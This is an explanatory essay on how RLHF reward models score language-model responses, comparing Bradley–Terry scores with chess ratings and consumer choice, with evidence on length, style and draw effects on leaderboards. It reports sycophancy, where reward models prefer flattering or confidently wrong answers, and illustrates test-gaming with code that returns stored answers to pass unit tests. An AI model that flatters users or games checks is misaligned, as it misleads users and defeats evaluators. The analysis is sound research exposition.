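### When a model or a checklist does the judging

Developers have since replaced many human annotators with language models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness it used a language model to choose between pairs of responses according to a short list of written principles. Those choices replaced human harmlessness labels in training the preference model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that the preferences in such data come from whatever does the labeling and no longer from a sample of people.

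Judging responses against principles fits the strength reading in one respect, because a judgment can be wrong. If a principle forbids helping with a crime, a model that favors a response explaining how to pick a neighbor's lock has misapplied it. But the principles can't be used to check whether the developer chose the right ones.

The instructions to such a model can combine judgment and taste. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes a prompt that describes a language model as an expert at judging the quality of online content, then asks it to predict which of two answers Reddit readers are more likely to upvote. The prompt explains that people often upvote answers because they are helpful, relevant, interesting or entertaining. The prediction can be checked against the vote counts, so the model can be wrong about which answer was more popular even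 if none of the readers were wrong to like it.

Rubric-based rewards don't use comparisons. A developer, an expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for a good response and assigns points to each. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets, and the points for those criteria add up to its reward. For a question about a medicine, a rubric might give three points for the correct dose, two for a warning about alcohol and one for plain language. A response that gives the correct dose in plain language but omits the warning would get 4 out of 6.

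Stiennon and colleagues had already used rubrics to evaluate finished summaries. Annotators rated accuracy from 1 to 7 and could give at most 5 to a summary that included anything not in the post.

A rubric has a zero and a unit that don't depend on how often annotators disagree. Its scores are also easier to interpret as strength for criteria that somebody can check, such as the dose. But a pharmacist and a patient might disagree about whether the dose should count three times as much as plain language. McFadden estimated such weights from people's choices, while the writer of a rubric sets them. Criteria such as "has a warm tone" also make the score depend on taste.

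### Two accounts of the ancestry

According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, statisticians originally developed the Bradley-Terry model for matches between many players, and Bradley and Terry's own aim in 1952 was to rank sports teams. Rawat describes the reward model's equation as a binary logit, the two-option version of McFadden's model. He traces a line from McFadden through economists' models of choices over time to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior. The line ends with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

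The first account is wrong about Bradley and Terry. *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* is named after a type of experiment in which each judge tries only some of the items, and its data probably came from taste tests. But the account is right that games came first, in Zermelo's paper on chess. Christiano and colleagues also mention chess, though they cite Elo rather than Zermelo.

Rawat is right about the mathematics, since a reward model is trained with the same loss an economist would minimize to fit a binary logit. His historical account is weaker, because Christiano and colleagues cite neither McFadden nor Thurstone. Rawat says that research explicitly connecting these fields still consists mostly of working papers.

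Both accounts leave out search engines. Stiennon and colleagues say their approach to reward modeling came from "learning to rank", a field in which researchers had used ratings and clicks to order search results. A click is a choice, but the person who clicks is usually looking for something that the page may or may not contain.

Luce is the closest link between reward modeling and McFadden's logit. McFadden started from Luce's model when he analyzed freeway routes, and Christiano and colleagues cite Luce directly. This suggests that the two methods share a source and that reward modeling did not derive from McFadden's logit.

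The paper that favors games also derives the equation as an economist would. It assumes that each response has a fixed, true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, this is the same as a random utility model in which preferences differ between people but stay fixed for each person. The paper calls these differences "bias" where an economist would call them "taste", and the equation can't be used to determine which word is correct.

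This derivation also attributes noise to a different source than the 2017 paper does. An annotator with a fixed bias would give the same answer every time, so the randomness comes entirely from which annotator makes the comparison. A lapse is momentary, so the same person might answer differently a minute later. Most comparisons in the summarization and InstructGPT projects have only one label, which isn't enough to distinguish fixed biases from lapses.

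### The working parts side by side

| Part | Psychophysics | Chess | Consumer choice | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item compared | Stimuli, such as weights or handwriting | Players | Products or ways to travel | Responses to the same prompt |
| Who or what decides | An observer | The rules of the game | The person who will use the product | An annotator or language model under a developer's instructions |
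| Meaning of noise | Varying impressions of a stimulus | Good days, bad days and luck | Influences on choice that the analyst can't see | Slips, wavering and differences between annotators |
| Treatment of disagreement | Part of each stimulus's spread when many observers take part | Does not arise, because nobody chooses the winner | Often modeled as heterogeneity | Reduced by screening and training, then pooled |
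| Unit | Spread of the discriminal processes | 400 points for a tenfold change in odds | Size of the noise, convertible into money if prices vary | Log-odds, sometimes rescaled before use |
| Check | Consistency of the scale, and a physical measure if there is one | Results of later games | Later choices | Unused comparisons, agreement with researchers and, rarely, a true reward |
| Use of the score | Describing stimuli or attitudes | Ranking players and forecasting results | Forecasting demand | Changing a language model so that its responses score higher |

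In the first two rows, reward modeling is closest to Hevner's study of handwriting, in which she told judges what to look for before they compared specimens. Scores are best read as strength when the instructions concern something another person could check, such as whether a summary misstates a post, and better read as taste when annotators say which response they would rather receive.

Developers mostly treat disagreement as error, since they select and train annotators to agree with them. This makes sense if the developers know what a good response is, but if they don't, it selects annotators who share their tastes.

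Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the choice of annotators mattered. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small difference suggests that the models had learned mostly what the annotators had in common, although all the annotators had passed the same screening. A separate set of annotators who hadn't been screened preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. So screening probably doesn't explain all of the agreement, but the agreement could still come from a shared taste rather than from recognizing the same quality.

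Reward models are also checked differently from chess ratings. New comparisons can test whether a reward model predicts annotators' choices, as later trips tested McFadden's model of commuters. But showing that the annotators chose the right thing requires a true reward, such as the score in an Atari game.

The unit starts out the same as in the other fields, but it has a new effect once developers use the score for training. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves too far from its original behavior. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best possible result under both the reward and the penalty multiplies the original odds between two responses by

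$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their rewards. Suppose that two responses were equally likely at first and annotators preferred one of them 73% of the time, so the gap is 0.99. If β is 1, the language model will end up producing the two responses in the same proportions, 73 to 27. If β is 0.5, the split becomes 88 to 12. For their main summarization models, Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, which would make the odds about 400 million to one.

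Real training moves the model toward this limit without reaching it. A fitted logit would predict that 27% of commuters take the less popular option. A language model trained with a small β would almost never produce the less popular response. That makes sense if the 27% who preferred it were mistaken, but it ignores what they wanted if they had different tastes.

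## Where the comparison with measured strength fails for model responses

Chess ratings measure strength because the rules decide who won, each player plays many games, and shared opponents link players who have never met. A reward model applies nearly the same equation to responses, but most responses meet none of these conditions.

### Readers decide who wins

Unlike in chess, a reader picks the winner when two responses are compared, so a response can win partly because of features like length or bold type.

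Users of a chat application run by the data company Scale AI sometimes see two anonymous responses side by side and say which they prefer, or that both are good or both bad. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Some of this difference may be deserved, since a longer response can contain more useful information.

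Readers may also favor a response because of where it appears. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a website where researchers compare two answers to a question about scientific literature. Response A won 9,107 votes and response B won 9,392, or 50.8% of these votes. B's share was about two standard errors above an even split, so any effect of position was small. Language models that act as judges can also favor a position. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi et al., 2026) presents software for running such judges, with an option to show them each pair in both orders.

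Position is fairly easy to handle because a developer can randomize it, much as chess organizers alternate who plays White. Randomizing keeps the scores in the right order but shrinks the gaps between them. Suppose one response should beat another 73% of the time, but appearing on the left adds 1 to a response's log-odds of winning. The better response then wins 88% of comparisons when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, or 69% overall, and the fitted gap falls from 1 to 0.8.

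Length doesn't average out in this way, because a long response is long in every comparison. Statisticians can try to subtract its effect instead. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind it, published a method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that it adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

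$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + \gamma z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by their combined length, and γ is the weight that voters give it. A difference of 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. The method can separate a model's score from the effect of length only because the difference in length varies from one comparison to the next.

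With these controls, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than formatting.

Scale AI used the same approach on newer models in September 2025 and added a control for how long each response took to load. Scale AI ranks each model by how many others clearly beat it, so several models can share a rank.

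| Model | Rank without controls | Controlling for loading time | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash could rank third or tenth, depending on which control Scale AI applied. The o3 model, which often returned plain text without headings or lists, rose four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that factors it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

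It isn't obvious which column is right. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, may make an answer both longer and better, and controlling for length would then understate the answer's quality. They add that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, so readers might disagree about whether it is decoration or part of a good answer.

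The effect of length also differs between groups of readers. Zhao and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.141 for length on their website, against published figures of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for a version with images and 0.33 for a version with web search. Their voters were researchers, who may be less impressed by length. But the website also removed most formatting, and its users asked different questions, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

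Readers often disagree about which response won, whereas any two people who watched the same chess game would agree on the result. Lushtaku and colleagues measured how well language-model judges matched individual votes on LMArena using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.08 and 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 comparisons themselves, their kappa was only 0.2.

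### Most responses are compared only once

Elo wanted at least 30 games before he treated a player's rating as established. In the data for training reward models, a response typically appears in one comparison. In InstructGPT's data, a response could appear in up to eight comparisons, but they all came from one contractor's ranking. Leaderboards also rarely collect repeated votes on the same responses. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that its video leaderboards were the first to allow several votes on one pair.

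The classical Bradley–Terry fit cannot produce usable scores when each response appears in only one comparison. The pairs share no responses, so their scores cannot be compared across pairs. Within each pair, the best-fitting score difference is infinite because one response won the only comparison.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. To estimate *N* separate scores from random comparisons, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as *N* log *N*. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 responses would need roughly a million comparisons, but a typical dataset of that size would have 50,000.

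A reward model avoids this problem because one network scores every response. In the paper's version, software first converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. The network then learns to predict scores from embeddings. Sports analysts do something similar when they estimate a new team's ability from its players and funding.

The researchers prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the gaps between the network's scores approach the gaps between the true ones. The proof assumes that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the embedding. It also assumes that few comparisons are extremely lopsided, because a response that nearly always wins gives little information about the size of the gap.

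A response's score depends mostly on how readers judged similar texts. This is like rating a new chess player after one game by looking at her age, her school and her favorite openings. The estimate could be quite good, but no chess federation would award a title based on it. The score can also reflect presentation. If long responses usually won in the training data, the network may give a high score to a new response that is merely padded.

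The same paper argues that developers often need only the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. Best-of-N sampling, for example, selects the same response with any scores that are in the right order. The paper assumes that annotators pick the truly better response at least half the time, and more often when the gap is large. Under that assumption, it proves that a model that predicts the annotators' choices well enough will also get most of the true order right.

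The theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85% of the annotators' choices, and the InstructGPT reward models matched about 72%. Such models may still get the order right, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

If only the order matters, developers may not need the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers tried a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It labels each response as a winner or a loser, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs, using an existing reward model to simulate an annotator with error rates from 5% to 38%. To test each new reward model, they used it to choose the best of 500 responses and checked the choice against the simulated annotator's scores. The classifier generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than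 10% of the labels were wrong.

The simulated annotator in these experiments had a definite score for every response. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover an order from sparse and noisy comparisons if there is one, but not that human comparisons contain a true order.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model also depends on the size of the score differences, not just the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 3 and 0. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal model's odds of producing A rather than B are 2.7 times the original model's odds under the first reward model and 20 times under the second.

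### Scores for different prompts have no common zero

Annotators almost always compare responses to the same prompt. The training loss therefore stays the same if we add a constant *c*(*x*) to the scores of all responses to a prompt *x*, because the constant cancels out:

$$\big(r(x, y_+) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_-) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)$$

Suppose annotators compared two recipes with each other and two proofs with each other. The chosen recipe scores 2 and the rejected one 1, while the chosen proof scores 1 and the rejected one 0. The loss on each comparison is 0.31. If we add 10 to both proofs' scores, each loss is still 0.31, but the rejected proof now scores 8 points more than the chosen recipe. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well.

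The two prompts are like two chess clubs whose members never play each other, and a large dataset contains tens of thousands of such prompts. A reward model still gives recipes and proofs scores that look comparable, but any difference between the two groups' scores comes from how the network generalizes, since nobody compared a recipe with a proof.

This is harmless as long as developers compare responses to the same prompt, as they do in best-of-N sampling. It also cancels out when they compare two models' average scores on the same prompts. It matters if they keep every response with a score above 2, or conclude from average scores that a model is better at recipes than at proofs.

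Even with a common zero, the scores might not have a common unit. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some questions are harder to judge than others, and compares the usual practice to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. If readers pick the better of two answers to a sum 95% of the time and the better of two poems 60% of the time, the score gaps are 2.94 and 0.41. But the poems may differ just as much in quality and be harder to judge.

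Sun suggests training a second network to estimate how much judgments of each response vary. Each response would then have its own spread, as in Thurstone's law. Standard reward modeling sets all the spreads equal, as Thurstone did in Case V.

Another solution is to compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found in simulations that this produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score than two responses to the same prompt, which are often about equally good and therefore hard to tell apart. The improvement was large when the researchers deliberately paired responses of middling quality, and mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten with the worst.

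It is unclear whether this would work with people. The simulated annotator could compare a recipe with a proof because it already had a number for each. A person would have to decide what it means for a recipe to be a better answer than a proof. If the annotator's own training only compared responses to the same prompt, its preferences between responses to different prompts would also have depended on arbitrary constants.

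### A draw doesn't mean that two models are equal

In chess, the favorite loses rating points after a draw, because the result suggests that the players are closer in strength than their ratings imply. Vote-based leaderboards have treated draws the same way. But if a user asks two chatbots for the capital of France and calls it a draw because both say Paris, that is hardly a reason to lower the stronger chatbot's rating.

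*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, not the team that studied Lichess games) tested whether draws help to rate models. The researchers used 106,000 votes on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. The researchers went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings with Elo's rule or one of three related systems. They compared updating after every vote with skipping the update after a draw. In both versions, they predicted every result, including the draws.

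Skipping draws improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo's rule, 1.1% for the Bradley–Terry model, and less for the other two systems. With Elo's rule on the image models, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so using less data doesn't explain the improvement.

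The team then asked the language model GPT-4.1 to score the questions in 3,000 of the text comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for questions that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The frequency of draws hardly varied with the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, where draws were between 4% and 11% less common.

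The difficulty of the questions can greatly change how often the same two models draw. Suppose one model answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while the other answers 98% and 40% correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 97% of the easy questions. On the hard ones, both are right 24% of the time and both are wrong 24% of the time. A user who calls a draw whenever both are right or both are wrong will therefore do so on 97% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones.

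The improvements in accuracy are modest, and a language model assigned the difficulty ratings. The weak link between draws and similar ratings is stronger evidence against interpreting draws as chess federations do.

A tie between responses can also cover different outcomes. Scale AI lets its users choose "both good" or "both bad", but its rating model counts either as a tie. On Zhao and colleagues' website, researchers called 1,746 comparisons a tie and marked both answers as bad in another 587. The rules of chess award half a point for a draw, but an analyst has to decide how to score two bad answers.

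### Ratings of whole models are closer to chess

Leaderboards avoid some of these problems by rating models rather than individual responses. Each model is compared with many others on thousands of prompts, so analysts can estimate its score directly. Both models in a comparison answer the same prompt, so scores from different prompts don't need a common zero.

Averaging also reduces the effect of readers' inconsistency. The judges Lushtaku and colleagues tested agreed only weakly with individual votes, but all except one produced a ranking of the models that correlated with the human-vote ranking at between 0.67 and 0.78. These figures are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 models. One judge's correlation of 0.69 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.92.

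Averaging does not remove an advantage that a model has in every comparison, such as a habit of writing long answers. The rating also depends on what people ask. Scale AI tested several versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Thinking helped on difficult prompts, but most weren't difficult. After the style controls, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without extended thinking and 1,067 with it. A leaderboard with harder questions might well reverse that order.

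Developers can also influence their models' ratings in a way that chess players, who compete under one name, can't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers privately tested models on Chatbot Arena and published only selected scores. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the published one will be about 15 points too high on average.

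Researchers can compare language models without readers' judgments by having the models play games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, with each model playing White in 20. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results and set the lowest rating to 0.

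Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest chess rating at 1,325, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 933 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The chess program Stockfish provided an external check by estimating each side's chance of winning after every move. By its estimates, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the higher-rated ones pulled ahead in the middle of the game. There is as much reason to call these ratings a measure of strength as there is for human chess ratings.

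These scores measure strength at chess, not general ability. In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and every deal appeared twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten. Even in poker, the ranking depended partly on what the researchers counted. xAI's Grok 4 came third in total winnings but won most of its matches against only three of its nine opponents.

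### When a test or proof checker decides

Some responses can be judged by fixed rules, much as a chess game can. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program tests whether a response succeeds. It may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, run code against unit tests, or check each step of a formal proof. A typical system gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and trains the language model to pass more often.

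Checking responses with a program restores much of what was missing. Bold type doesn't affect the program's result, and a response can pass or fail without being compared with another. A score of 0 means failure whatever the prompt, so the zero point is no longer arbitrary. If two responses pass, they tie because both met the standard.

The results can also be used to rate models much as chess players are rated. Each attempt is a contest between a model and a problem, and the log-odds of passing equal the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, which psychologists use for exams. Unlike chess opponents, the problems in a fixed set never change in strength, provided that the answers don't leak into the models' training data.

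In these cases the scores do measure strength, but only at what the program checks. If a user asks for a function that sorts lists and the tests try it on five lists, a function that only returns stored answers for those five will pass, even though it can't sort any others. A chess player who exploits the rules still wins, because the rules define winning, but unit tests only approximate what the user wanted. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question.

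Most everyday requests have no program that can check the response. In Scale AI's data, coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning tasks another 4.0%. Even if a program could reliably check all of these, about five sixths of the prompts would still need a reader to judge the responses.

Many other responses contain claims that someone could check. In an answer about scientific literature, for instance, a cited paper either supports the claim or it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to sort citations by whether they supported the claim, and estimated how each kind affected researchers' votes. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones had a weight of −0.154. In an earlier study of a website where a more general audience voted on search-based chatbots, the corresponding weights were 0.29 and 0.27, so irrelevant citations helped a response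 about as much as supporting ones. Both sets of voters could have checked the citations, but only the researchers' votes seem to have depended on whether the citations supported the claims.

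## Where the comparison with consumer taste fails for model responses

Someone who buys a coffee machine pays for it and lives with the results. Paying gives her a reason to choose carefully. Using the machine teaches her things that outsiders don't know, so she can pick a different brand next time. If no machine is worth its price, she can keep her money. Economists who accept the consumer as the final judge, as Taussig did, need only think that she has more reason to choose carefully and better information than anyone who might overrule her, even if she sometimes chooses badly.

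An annotator who compares two chatbot answers about coffee machines has a much weaker claim to the last word.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

The developer pays the annotator to make the comparison, and a bad choice has little effect on the annotator unless it differs from what the researchers would have chosen. The annotator will probably never buy the machine that the better answer recommends. A user who had no part in the comparison will later act on a similar answer.

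An aunt buying a sweater for her nephew may choose by her own taste or by guessing his. If she guesses, she can be wrong. Even if the sweater's value depends entirely on his taste, she is judging a fact, namely what he will like. An annotator who picks the answer that users would prefer is also judging a fact about other people's taste, and can also be wrong.

Annotators don't spend money, so a developer can't convert score gaps into willingness to pay the way a market researcher can when prices vary. Most annotators also have to pick one of the two answers even if both are useless, so the resulting scores don't show that either answer was worth having.

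People who vote on leaderboards are closer to consumers because they ask their own questions. But they pay nothing for the answers, and some of them may only be trying out the website.

### Preferences that are mistakes by the chooser's own aims

Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether he can also take ibuprofen. One answer cheerfully tells him to go ahead. The other warns that the combination can cause bleeding and suggests asking a pharmacist. He prefers the first answer because it is clear and reassuring.

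He has made a mistake by his own standards. He asked because he wanted to avoid harm, and he would withdraw his choice if he learned that the first answer was false. A drinker who enjoyed a beer has no similar reason to change his opinion of it after learning how the brewery made it.

Consumers make such mistakes too, like the driver who forgets depreciation when she works out the cost of driving to work. But these mistakes are a bigger problem when people compare chatbot answers. A drinker can taste both beers before choosing, whereas someone who could reliably tell which of two answers was correct would often not have needed to ask. Economists call products like these answers credence goods. The usual example is a car repair, which the customer may be unable to judge even after paying for it.

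### Confident and flattering answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how different errors affect annotators' overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each of 900 texts, most of them written by language models, contained any of ten types of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material also lowered it, but much less.

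This could mean that the raters didn't care much about accuracy, or that they didn't notice the errors. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. The researchers told the language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and with uncertainty, and collected ratings of 1,500 outputs. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

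Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes the other, since better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of a mistake, although they knew what they were looking for and don't claim to be unbiased.

Raters may also favor sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and then used these features to predict which response annotators had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed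 a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

For a more direct test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

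The test was deliberately hard. Each flattering answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up. They also weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so hurt pride can't explain their choices. They seem to have found the false answers convincing.

### Newer evidence on raters and users

Recent reward models still favor confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a major benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. A reward model that can identify wrong answers should score the hedged one higher, because a hedged error is less misleading. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6%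 on average.

The evidence on flattery has become more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. For three sets of human comparisons, they had a language model grade how agreeable the responses were and whether the user's claims were valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

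| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the figures weaken the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter. Their conclusion is fair for Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers played the part of users, and for Community Alignment, a project that recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. It is less convincing for Chatbot Arena, where voters most strongly preferred agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. These voters were real users, so they should be the closest of the three groups to consumers.

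People who use a chatbot for themselves can make the same mistake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, even though such responses could harm their judgment. If users replaced hired annotators, they would be judging for themselves rather than for others, but they could still make this mistake.

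Having several annotators check each comparison may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators working under the same conditions may be biased in the same direction, in which case they will agree with one another and pass the usual quality checks.

### Separating tone from correctness

These studies arguably concern only answers with facts in them, and taste may still be the right notion for tone, length and humor. If one reader likes jokes in a recipe and another doesn't, neither is mistaken. A person who shares a poem may want encouragement more than criticism, and a warm response then gives them what they want.

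This reply is right about jokes in recipes. But the annotator gives a single verdict on the whole response, so the reply helps with most responses only if we can separate the matters of taste from everything else.

Writers can often separate a response's tone from its content. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. A response can tell users that they are brilliant and still correct their arithmetic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment that rewrote moral advice in a tone more receptive to the other person's view but kept the underlying judgment. Participants rated whether the original or the rewrite would make someone more likely to listen, on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely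 the rewrite). Rewrites of human responses averaged 1.00, while rewrites of model responses averaged only 0.24, perhaps because the original model responses were already more receptive. Since the advice was the same, we can treat these preferences as taste without much worry.

Readers find it harder to separate accuracy from tone. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but no less accurate. Annotators had instructions to judge accuracy in absolute terms, but they still marked the response down for factual errors. Apparently a bad overall impression affected their answers to the narrower questions, so asking about tone and accuracy separately may not produce independent judgments.

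Some features of tone also carry information. "I'm not sure" can be a verbal habit, but it also indicates how far to trust the answer, and that indication can be accurate or inaccurate. An answer about ibuprofen is shorter and more pleasant to read if it leaves out the bleeding risk, but preferring that version would still be a mistake.

Fein and colleagues tried to separate these features inside the reward model. They compared the network's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it. Each reward model then scored plain answers higher on questions where it could identify the correct answer and hedged answers higher where it couldn't, which is roughly what a reader should want. Similar corrections reduced biases about length and the order of answers. The method works best on surface features like these.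 It didn't remove sycophancy, the bias that most confuses what users like with what is true, probably because sycophancy depends on how a response relates to what the user believes.

### One score for people who differ

Annotators would want different things even if nobody made mistakes. Most reward models receive the prompt and the response but no information about who made the comparison, so they combine everyone's choices into one score.

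In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when choices depend on "hidden context", standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Hidden context is anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's income or the instructions for that batch of data. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a network flexible enough to give each response any score. Zermelo proved a similar result for complete tournaments, where the fitted strengths rank players in the same order as their points.

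In this example, 100 annotators rank three responses to a request for feedback on an essay. A is blunt, B is diplomatic and C is rambling. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Sixty annotators | Forty annotators | Total | Fitted scores imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | 60 to 40 for A | 42 to 58 |
| A against C | A | C | 60 to 40 for A | 78 to 22 |
| B against C | B | B | 100 to 0 for B | 82 to 18 |

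Response A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are 1.24, 1.55 and 0, so B ranks first, even though 60% of annotators think A is best.

Nobody ranks B last, so it isn't an absurd choice, and some people favor the Borda count because it rewards compromises like this. But a developer who trains a reward model in the usual way has adopted this voting rule, probably without meaning to.

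C also affects the result, though nobody likes it best. If annotators compared only A and B, A would win. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In this example, A scores higher than B if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, and lower if it makes up more. If an early version of a language model often rambles, it could therefore produce data that favor diplomacy over bluntness.

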